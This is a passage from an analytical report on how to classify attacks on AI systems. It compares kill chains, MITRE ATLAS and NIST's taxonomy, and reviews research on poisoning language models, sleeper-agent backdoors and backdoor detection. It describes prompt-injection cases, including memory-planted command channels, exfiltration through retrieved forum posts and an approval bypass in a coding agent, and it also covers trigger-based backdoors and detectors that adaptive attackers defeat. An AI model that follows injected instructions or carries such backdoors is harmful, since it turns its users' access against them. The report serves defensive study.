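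In other attacks, researchers used prompt injection to make Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin run code that installed conventional malware. The malware had its own control channel and its own way of staying on the machine. Brodt and colleagues say the language model served only as the entry point. ATT&CK already covers everything after that point.

The cases have also come to look more like ordinary intrusions. None of the three from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. No case has more than five. Applications gained more permissions over the same period, and an attack can spread or persist only if the application's permissions allow it. The sample is made up of prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so it shows what attackers could do with these systems but not how often they do it.

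Two of the stages, reconnaissance and command and control, are supported by very few cases. The only case with reconnaissance is a research demonstration from August 2024. Traditional reconnaissance comes before the intrusion, but in this case the prompt carries it out after the attacker has got in. ATT&CK calls this later activity Discovery. For command and control, Brodt and colleagues count only attacks that work through the model itself, and there are two. In one, instructions in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a public website for new commands. In the other, Microsoft's Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during a session.

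Persistence has more cases, but about half depend on a generous definition. In nine of the 17, the malicious text sits in an email, message or document until the application retrieves it again. An infected attachment also stays in a mailbox until someone opens it a second time, and analysts would not normally count that as persistence. An assistant differs in that it may return to the text without anyone choosing to open it. Still, leaving these nine out of the persistence count reduces the number of attacks with four or more stages from 22 to 17. Text that an attacker gets into an agent's memory fits the definition much better, since the agent reads it in every later session.

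The kill chain also starts late, with no phase for preparing the weapon, which Lockheed Martin's older chain had. Brodt and colleagues explain the near-absence of reconnaissance by noting that attackers usually work out the later steps in advance, while writing the prompt for a particular application. ATLAS's AI Attack Staging is meant to cover this kind of preparation, tailored to a known target. Because the kill chain leaves it out, the fact that its seven stages describe 36 attacks is not evidence that a staging column is unnecessary.

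Familiar stages are still useful for planning defences. Brodt and colleagues sort existing defences by stage and find that most research has focused on keeping malicious prompts out and stopping models from following them. They count three types of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. A company that treats prompt injection as a single event might miss this imbalance.

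### NVIDIA's shorter chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. For agents, it adds an iterate and pivot loop, in which an attacker may spread to other data sources, rewrite the agent's goals or have it fetch new instructions.

In NVIDIA's chain, "poison" means getting malicious input to wherever the model will process it. This includes prompt injection, corrupted training data and altered images, so the chain covers attacks outside the definition of promptware. "Hijack" is the point when the model's output begins to serve the attacker.

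NVIDIA's example is an application that answers questions using a company's documents and also collects posts from a public forum. The attacker studies the application, learns that it takes in forum posts, and writes one with hidden instructions. When another user asks about a related topic, the application retrieves the post along with internal documents. The model then puts the contents of those documents into its answer in a form that makes the user's browser send them to the attacker. The post stays in the collection, so the theft can happen again. An ATT&CK user might record this as Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence and Exfiltration.

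NVIDIA draws the opposite conclusion, saying that traditional security models "don't fully capture" these attack surfaces, but the goals in its own chain are all familiar. It covers preparation under recon, where attackers probe the application and try out injected content, and where NVIDIA advises making models resistant to attacks that transfer from other models. This supports the idea that Reconnaissance could include part of what ATLAS calls staging, though the heading would then have to cover testing an attack as well as gathering information.

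### Whether reading text is execution

The two main sources supporting this view classify prompt injection differently. MITRE puts it under Execution. Brodt and colleagues put it under initial access and have no execution stage, because they treat running code on a computer as a possible result at the end of the chain.

The false invoice from the first section suggests a way to reconcile them. Sending the email was Initial Access, and getting the employee to open it so that code ran was Execution. In an indirect prompt injection, the assistant takes the employee's place. The email puts the attacker's text in front of the model, and the model follows it. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* divides the attack this way, treating exposure to untrusted content as Initial Access and the model's processing of it as Execution. NVIDIA's split between poison and hijack is similar.

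There is good reason to think of a model following instructions as execution, because in many attacks on ordinary software the attacker supplies data that the computer treats as commands. Brodt and colleagues find this root cause in SQL injection, script injection, operating system command-line injection and prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's hotel review as one piece of text, and in its catalogue of software weaknesses MITRE says that such models "are designed to treat all instructions as legitimate".

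An assistant can summarise a malicious email, and so process the instruction inside it, without obeying that instruction. If processing were enough, every message an assistant read would count as execution. Pillar Security avoids this by counting processing as execution only when the model misbehaves. It compares this misbehaviour to a buffer overflow, where unexpected input puts a program into a state its author never planned. The comparison fits the result better than the mechanism, because a model that obeys an injected instruction does the same kind of calculation as one that obeys its user.

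The analogy is also imperfect because a database given the same command in the same state will do the same thing, while a model may follow an instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. A red team that tries an injection once and fails has therefore learned little about whether the system is safe.

In some cases, the model only produces misleading text for a person to read, and does not send a message, change a file or run a program. In October 2023, hidden text in an image changed what GPT-4V said about the image, and in December 2024, hidden text on web pages distorted ChatGPT's search answers. "Execution" is a strange name for such cases, and "Impact" might describe the attacker's purpose better.

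It seems most useful to count an injection as Execution when the model acts on it, for example by calling one of the application's tools. That would keep the tactic close to its ordinary meaning and give defenders something to look for, since an agent's tool calls can be logged even if the injection starts no unusual process on a computer. NVIDIA recommends checking that each call fits the user's original request. An assistant that sends out a contract when its user asked for a summary of the day's email would fail that check.

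### Whether overriding a refusal is privilege escalation

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and operators add their own instructions. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore these limits. Brodt and colleagues treat it as privilege escalation, though they accept that a model has no administrator account for an attacker to take over. By "privilege" they mean the model's willingness to use abilities it has but is supposed to withhold.

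The comparison works in that an attacker who gets past a limit gains something the limit was meant to prevent. It works best when the limit controls an action. In one of the 36 cases, researchers attacking the coding assistant Cursor bypassed the step where a user approves the assistant's actions, and could then run code. This is similar to Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism, a Privilege Escalation technique already in ATT&CK, which covers getting past the checks an operating system makes before it grants higher permissions.

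This view works less well for a chatbot that someone has prompted into using abusive language. Neither the chatbot nor the person typing can reach any more files or accounts than before. Only what the chatbot will say has changed. The 13 techniques that Rees lists under Privilege Escalation in Version 20 deal with things like accounts, access tokens and processes, and none mentions a model's refusals.

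An attacker can also gain privileges without overriding any refusal. Suppose a stranger emails an AI assistant that is allowed to read its owner's files. The stranger cannot read them, but if the assistant follows an instruction in the email, the stranger in effect has the assistant's access. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. If the instruction looks like routine office work, the model may have nothing to refuse. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that initial access may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway.

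They do not always apply that distinction in their count of 33 cases. For GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the entry under privilege escalation is "Zero-click RAG". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and adding them to what the model reads, and "zero-click" means the victim did not have to click on anything. The label describes how the text reached the model, not how anyone overcame a refusal. The entry for EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the same problem. The count is therefore better evidence that attackers get models to act against their owners' wishes than that attackers usually have to jailbreak the models first.

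None of this requires a new tactic. A confused deputy can go under Privilege Escalation because the attacker gains access they did not have, and a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text can go under whatever goal the text serves. But a team can't carry over the whole Privilege Escalation stage and its usual defences from ordinary intrusions. Removing administrator rights from an employee's account doesn't affect whether a model refuses a request, although giving an assistant access to fewer files would limit what an attacker could get through a confused deputy.

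### What the 832 banned accounts show

The view is best supported for attackers who use AI as a tool. All the activity that Guru and colleagues recorded in the 832 banned Claude accounts fitted ATT&CK, across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Apart from developing malware and other capabilities, the most common activities were disguising files or code (64.7% of accounts), collecting data from local systems (55.9%) and impairing defences (54.9%), all of which intruders did long before chatbots.

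The matrix was less useful for judging how dangerous an account was. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with the risk score Anthropic gave it. Guru and colleagues also found a gap in the matrix around AI agents that run an intrusion themselves. They propose filling it with cross-cutting categories, which would apply to many techniques at once and leave the existing tactics in place.

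The study covers attackers who use AI, so it can't be used to judge whether those tactics also suit attacks on models. Its data would be much the same whether or not ATT&CK had a suitable category for poisoning a spam filter.

The method also made it hard to notice activity that did not fit the existing categories. The researchers looked for techniques that matched version 18, which had no entry for prompt injection. If an account had used Claude to prepare an injection against another company's assistant, the researchers could have recorded it only under a broader heading, such as developing capabilities. The sample contained only accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, so it would probably also have missed anyone who sent Claude thousands of ordinary-looking questions to train a rival model.

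## The view that attacks on models should not be sorted by stage

Both views so far sort an attack by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and differ only about which columns the matrix should have. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning usually describe an attack by when it happens in the model's life and by what the attacker wants, can change and knows. On this view, a row of stages describes most attacks on models poorly, whichever columns it uses.

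NIST's taxonomy is the main source for this view, but Vassilev and colleagues do not offer the taxonomy as a replacement for threat matrices. They cover only attacks that exploit the learning itself, and leave attacks on the platforms that models run on to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies". The case against sorting attacks by stage therefore goes beyond what they claim.

### How NIST describes an attack

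The March 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then places each attack at the training or deployment stage. These are stages in the life of the model rather than steps in an attacker's progress.

NIST defines the attacker's goal by the property of the system the attack violates. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker. A privacy compromise reveals restricted information about the training data or the model. Attacks on generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's limits on what people may do with the system.

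Attackers also differ in what they control. They may be able to change the training data (with or without its labels), the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code or the finished model's inputs. Some can only send queries. With generative AI, an attacker may instead control a document or web page that the model will read. Finally, attackers differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker might know the design but not the parameters.

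Combining these dimensions gives the attack classes, of which these are the main ones:

| Attack class | Stage of the model's life | What the attacker controls | What the attack violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Inputs | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Training data | Integrity, for a few chosen inputs |
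| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then deployment | Training data and later inputs | Integrity, for inputs with the trigger |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Queries | Privacy of the training data |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Queries | Privacy of the model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Material the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Jailbreaking | Deployment | Queries | Limits on misuse |

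The scheme shows some differences between attacks that a matrix does not. Vassilev and colleagues note, for example, that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and later inputs. A defender who can rule out either kind of control can therefore rule out that form of the attack.

### Attacks without an intrusion

Suppose a hospital lets outside researchers query a model that it trained on the records of patients with a certain illness. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which would reveal that the person has the illness. The attacker doesn't need to break in first or do anything afterward. An energy-latency attack is similarly short. The attacker, with only black-box access, sends inputs that make the model use far more computing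 than usual. An analyst could file the first attack under Exfiltration and the second under Impact, but most of the other stages would be empty in both cases.

This is a better argument against kill chains than against ATT&CK, where an intrusion may skip columns. A single input may also require a lot of preparation. The emails that got past Proofpoint's filter looked like isolated messages, but Pearce and Landers had first copied the filter.

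NIST's scheme covers both of the ATLAS tactics that ATT&CK lacks, but not as stages. It treats what ATLAS calls AI Model Access as an attacker's capability, such as being able to send queries. It treats building a stand-in for the target as a method open to attackers with limited knowledge, who craft poisoned examples on a surrogate model and transfer them to the target. If access is a fact about the attacker, there is no need to decide whether it should have its own column in a matrix.

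A description that begins with "the attacker can send queries" seems right for a paying customer, who had access before thinking of an attack. But it seems wrong for Storm-2139, the group that used other people's credentials to reach Microsoft's service, because it leaves out how the group got access, which Microsoft could have prevented.

Agents are the hardest case for this view because a single injected instruction can lead to a long series of actions. The 2025 edition covered agent security in about half a page and called research on it early-stage. Five of its six authors, including Hamin, later wrote the November 2026 draft on agents, which adds a separate index of attacks on them. According to NIST, the draft still arranges attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories do not show the order in which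 a hijacked agent acts.

The draft also says "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition said "AI". The change has no technical meaning. President Trump issued an executive order in September telling federal agencies to swap the terms (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### What a claim about robustness has to state

The best argument for NIST's approach comes from testing. Suppose a company says that its spam filter is 90% accurate even under attack. To check this, a tester has to know which attacks count. Let S(x) be the set of all altered versions of a message x that the attacker is able to produce. The filter's accuracy against that attacker is

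the share of test messages (x, y) for which f(x′; θ) = y for every x′ in S(x)

where y is the right answer, as before. Allowing the attacker more changes makes S(x) larger and can only lower the result. A company that never says what S(x) contains has made a claim that nobody can refute, since it can always reply that a successful attack was outside the rules.

A tester's knowledge of the model matters because nobody can try every x′ in a large set. The tester has to search for one that works, and someone who can see the parameters will search much better than someone who sees only answers. If a tester who knows little about the model finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Researchers therefore study white-box attacks, even though real attackers seldom know so much. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for studying them is to test systems against the worst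 case.

Poisoning needs a different limit. Let D be the honest training examples and P the examples that the attacker adds, and suppose the attacker can add at most m of them. The damage that such an attacker can do is

the largest error of f( · ; θ*(D ∪ P)) over all P with at most m examples

The parameters θ* come from training on the honest and poisoned examples together, so evaluating each candidate P requires retraining the model, or at least estimating the result. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. Solving it may require white-box access to the model and data. An attacker can use the cruder method of mislabelling examples without knowing much about the model, but may need to corrupt a large share of them.

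A defence can look effective against one attacker and fail against another. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Severi and co-authors on two methods of cleaning training data that had been effective for image classifiers. The methods failed to protect malware classifiers from a backdoor attack in which the attacker could not choose the labels. That restriction is realistic for malware, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database, but antivirus products decide how to label it. Both the kind of data and the attacker's abilities had changed, so the result does not show which mattered. The claim that a defence stops backdoors is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies both.

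A tactic supplies none of this information. "Persistence through a poisoned model" could describe an attacker who added ten examples or one who rewrote half the training set. NIST's headings are only a start, because they do not set m or define S(x). Two teams can both report black-box attacks with control of training data and still have tested quite different things. Vassilev and colleagues themselves complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because assumptions and methods differ.

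### One poisoned filter, described twice

In 2008, Nelson and co-authors published a poisoning attack on spam filters that shows what each kind of description leaves out. The attacker sends spam containing many words common in legitimate mail. After training on this spam, the filter associates those words with junk and starts discarding mail that people want.

In NIST's terms, this is an attack on predictive AI at the training stage. The attacker's goal is an availability breakdown, since people will stop using a filter that loses their mail. The attacker controls some of the training examples but doesn't need to falsify their labels, because the messages really are spam. In the published version, the attacker has white-box knowledge of the training algorithm, the features the filter uses, its training data and the model.

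Written as a row of ATLAS tactics, the same attack against a company might look like this:

| Tactic | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The attacker learns that the company retrains its filter on incoming mail, and what its ordinary mail looks like |
| Resource Development | The attacker writes the messages and sets up accounts to send them |
| AI Attack Staging | The messages enter the training data and the filter learns from them |
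| Impact | The filter discards invoices and other legitimate mail |

There is no obvious entry for Initial Access, because sending email to a company is not the same as getting into its network.

The NIST description leaves out the accounts, the sending of the messages and the wait before the next round of training. The description would be the same if the attacker had broken into a server and added the messages directly to the training data, though the company would investigate a break-in very differently. The row of tactics omits how many messages the attacker needed, who set the labels and how much the attacker knew about the filter. Without these details, a red team could not repeat the attack or tell whether a proposed defence had faced a serious test.

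The row also omits a difference that matters for detection. If the attacker instead wanted the filter to accept one particular false invoice, an analyst might change only the last line, from Impact to Defense Evasion. In NIST's scheme, the attack would change from availability poisoning to targeted poisoning, which is much harder to defend against. Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary measures of accuracy because the filter gets worse at everything, but a filter that makes one extra mistake looks as good as it did before.

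### What to look for next

A security operations team watches a company's systems and responds to alerts. If it finds four hundred strange messages in the filter's training data, it can use NIST's taxonomy to identify the attack, but it needs to know what the attacker did before and will do next. The row of tactics can lead the team to ask who sent the messages, what else those accounts sent, and whether the filter has trained on the messages yet. Deleting them may be enough if it hasn't, but otherwise the company will probably have to retrain the filter.

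Vassilev and colleagues concede part of this. They say their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI systems given these attacks. They also note that many defences lack any proof that they work, and that theoretical results show limits on what defences can achieve. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If a company can't rely on preventing attacks, its operations team has to notice them. A list of attackers' abilities is less useful on its own for this, since the team needs to know what to watch for.

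Still, the operations teams' reply is a little unfair to NIST on poisoning. Sorting attacks by stage of the model's life also sorts the opportunities to stop them, even though the stages follow the developer's timetable rather than the attacker's. A company can clean its data before training, use a training method that limits the influence of odd examples, inspect the finished model before releasing it, and then monitor its accuracy. One early cleaning method, also from Nelson and co-authors, tests each example and leaves it out if adding it makes the model less accurate.

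An evasion attack has no series of stages, because it is over once the model gets the attacker's input wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a company cannot expect detection to be easier.

### Attempts to join the two approaches

The networking company Cisco has tried to combine the structure of a threat matrix with coverage of a model's whole life. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The framework covers every phase from collecting data to responding to incidents, and adds 25 categories of harmful content.

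Cisco's objectives are not stages, however. MITRE puts direct prompt injection under Execution, while Cisco puts it under Goal Hijacking, which describes what happens to the system. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one objective but acknowledge that it may serve several or be an intermediate step in a longer attack. The framework includes the life cycle from NIST's approach but has no level for what the attacker knows, the part of that approach most useful for testing.

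They criticize ATLAS mainly for gaps in its coverage. They rate it "No" on content safety, on systems with several agents or tools, on data other than text, and on combining all of these in one scheme. They rate it "Partial" on the model's life cycle and on supply chains, and "Yes" on AI security. NIST's taxonomy gets "Yes" on the life cycle and "Partial" on everything else, and Cisco's own framework gets "Yes" on every criterion.

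Some of these ratings look harsh. ATLAS includes MITRE's attack on a face identification service, which used images, and MITRE has added many techniques for agents since Cisco published its assessment. The complaint about content safety is fairer, but a matrix of attackers' behaviour may reasonably leave out harmful content that no attacker caused. None of the ratings is a reason not to sort attacks by stage, since MITRE could fill all of these gaps by adding techniques.

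Researchers at Orange Innovation Poland, part of the telecommunications company Orange, assess ATLAS more favourably. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) consider how defenders could share information about attacks on AI. They find ATLAS "more suitable for operational use" than guidance from Google or the EU's cybersecurity agency, because a company can feed it directly into the threat information it already collects. They criticise existing threat intelligence in general because its categories do not fit some of the new techniques.

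Krawczyk and colleagues want to add indicators of compromise for AI, which are traces that show an attack has taken place. For ordinary intrusions, these include the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that attackers use. The researchers propose indicators for each phase of the AI supply chain and for the things it produces, such as datasets and models. They also discuss how to measure whether a new item resembles a known bad one. Exact fingerprints would often miss a match, since even a little further training changes a model's file. This would join the two approaches in practice, with the operations team using the model's life cycle to decide where to look for the indicators.

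Their review also suggests why fuller descriptions of attacks may be hard to get. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, had 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Contributors can record the attacker's intent and the life-cycle phase, both of which NIST's approach depends on, but these fields are optional and most reports leave them blank.

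## Persistence in a model's weights and an agent's memory

A spam filter poisoned to discard invoices keeps discarding them after the spammer has closed every account that sent it mail. Analysts who think the existing stages are enough can record this as Persistence. Others would object that the spammer has no foothold, since they cannot log in, run a command or read a file. The disagreement matters in practice because companies decide what to clean up based on how an intruder persisted, and the usual measures do not change what a filter has learned.

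### What counts as a foothold

ATT&CK and ATLAS both have a Persistence tactic, which covers ways of keeping access to systems "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". MITRE's examples in ATT&CK are replacing legitimate code and adding code that runs when a computer starts, while its examples in ATLAS are "poisoned training data or manipulated AI models".

The ATLAS examples stretch the definition of persistence. An intruder who adds startup code can return to the computer and give it new commands, but someone who poisons training data may never have had access to any system and keeps only an influence on the model's behaviour. An attacker who planted a backdoor can use it whenever they can get the right input to the model, much as an intruder can use a hidden account. The spammer can do nothing more with the damaged filter. The damage lasts, but so does the damage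 from wiping a disk, which ATT&CK classifies under Impact rather than Persistence.

It therefore seems reasonable to call a change persistence if the attacker can use it again or if it keeps carrying out the attacker's instructions, as adware does by showing advertisements every time a computer starts. Backdoors and planted memories usually qualify, but the damaged filter does not.

Poisoning the target model can fall under either Persistence or AI Attack Staging, depending on the attacker's purpose. A spammer who plants a backdoor to get one false invoice through a filter next month is staging an attack, while one who wants to get past the filter for years is maintaining persistence. An analyst who finds the backdoor may not be able to tell which the spammer intended.

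### Malicious code and learned behaviour

A model file contains weights (the parameters θ) and sometimes code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the two as separate problems. Malicious code in a model file is ordinary malware that can run as soon as someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against it, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find.

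Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as one that follows a conditional rule. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x, then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) otherwise

The trigger is the input that wakes the backdoor, p_base is the model's normal behaviour, and p_target is the behaviour the attacker chose.

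MITRE grades embedding malware in a model as "realized", meaning real attackers have done it, but grades poisoning a model's weights only as "demonstrated". Yet it grades poisoning training data, which is one way to poison weights, as "realized".

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents and hope that developers collect them. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

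Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and behaving normally otherwise. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

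The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and the rises at the end of training were above 200.

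These results suggest that m, the most examples an attacker can add to the training data, matters much more than its share of the total. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that use tools.

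These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. Developers also do a lot of further training to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive that training.

Adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present, but it never did. When they trained the model on the same 5,000 examples together with 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. A company that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could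 therefore conclude that the batch is harmless, then create the backdoor by adding it to its own training data.

### Training a backdoor out

Once a model has trained on clean data D and poisoned data P, deleting P does not change its parameters θ*(D ∪ P). The most dependable remedies are to retrain on D alone or to restore a copy of the model saved before it trained on P. Retraining a large model can be extremely expensive, and both remedies require knowing what P was or when it arrived.

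Further training may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and co-authors at Anthropic published in January 2024, gave early evidence of this. They trained language models with backdoors, one of which produced a fixed hostile sentence and another insecure computer code. They then applied the standard safety methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs that bring out bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all three methods. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

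Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch languages, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They think continued clean training may eventually remove some backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a specialised form of adversarial training, applied to a model's internal values, that improved backdoor removal even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

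The largest of these removal studies, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model acting as an agent. When the trigger was present, the agent would take an action such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. A defender who did not know the trigger then planted a second backdoor and trained it out, hoping to remove the first as a side effect.

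Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the first survived wholly or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training out the second backdoor then removed most of what was left. Afterward, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In models that already had two to four backdoors, planting the new one erased only about 36% of them.

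This is much better than the *Sleeper Agents* result, but the two are hard to compare. Huang and colleagues used one fairly small model, and their attacker did not design the backdoors to survive this treatment. They also found traces of the original trigger inside a model that had returned to normal behaviour. The model may still detect the trigger without acting on it, so testing its behaviour can't confirm that the backdoor is completely gone.

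A backdoor is harder to remove when it shares components with the model's ordinary functions, because deleting it also damages those functions. This seems to be true of the backdoor studied by Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which switches the output language of models with up to 24 billion parameters. They identified the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) most involved in responding to the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. Depending on the model, the two groups had between three and six heads in common.

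*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that many internal features were reliably active when a backdoor's trigger was present, but that switching them off rarely stopped the triggered behaviour. Switching off certain other features, in the main stream of information between the model's layers, could stop it. A feature that is useful for detecting a backdoor may therefore be useless for disabling it.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

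A company that downloads a model usually has no record of its training data, so it must examine the model itself. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft does this without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance. It relies on poisoned models memorising their poisoned examples unusually well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, finds strings that recur in them, and tests each string as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the input and give less varied answers.

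The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of one. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft reports good results with few false alarms on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. But the scanner needs the model file, so customers who can only query a model can't use it. It also works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger for the insecure-code backdoor in most, but not all, of six models.

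Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not rely on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal values on ordinary inputs. They then give both models a new input x and add up the differences over all layers l:

s(x) = Σ ‖ h_l(x; reference) − h_l(x; suspect) ‖

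Here h_l is the list of values inside a model at layer l. The reference model was trained on the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so s(x) should be large for inputs that activate a backdoor. On a reconstruction of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models, inputs with the trigger scored about 11 standard deviations above ordinary inputs, and inputs that nearly matched the trigger scored about four above.

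The near misses matter because a defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to try it by chance. The test was somewhat favourable to the defender. Haselhorst and colleagues used 5,180 prompts written by a language model that had not been told about the backdoors, but they specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. A defender whose collection lacks them might see nothing. The researchers also found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves, which casts some doubt on Microsoft's method.

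Detectors tend to do worse once the attacker knows about them. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. The method failed on all 16 backdoors made by an attacker who had adapted to it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own detector against one adaptive attacker. That attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but others may do better. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

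### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will defeat every practical detector. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval.

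Let h be the model that honest training would produce, with outputs +1 and −1, and let h̃ be the one the company delivers. The company also keeps a secret key. With the key it can turn any application x into a nearly identical x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm counts as efficient if someone could feasibly run it to completion.

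The two main results each depend on an unproved assumption from cryptography. The first assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company can then plant a backdoor in a model trained by any method, and a bank that can only send queries will never find it. A bank that can look inside the model might, because the construction doesn't disguise the parts it adds to the model.

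The second result covers a bank that has the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies only to a particular kind of simple network, in which the first layer is made of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The company follows the training procedure correctly and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption.

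They also considered a bank that trains the model further as a precaution. They showed that any neural network can be rebuilt with one more layer so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. The first kind of backdoor can therefore be made to survive such training. They left open whether the second kind could survive it.

The theorems are about an attacker who trains the model, so they don't apply directly to an outsider who publishes 250 documents. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. The second result also doesn't cover today's large language models, because their developers train every layer. But the theorems do rule out a general test that would make it safe to accept a model from someone untrustworthy.

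*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses a statistical argument to reach a similar conclusion, that under very general conditions no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker or the data. The experiments fit this result. Microsoft's scanner, for instance, relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training data, and fails if it hasn't.

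Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, so that a tiny change to the input no longer matters. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes a way to remove every backdoor from a model without looking inside it, if the correct answers roughly follow a certain kind of simple mathematical pattern, which they may not in real tasks.

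### Whether changed weights are just an altered program

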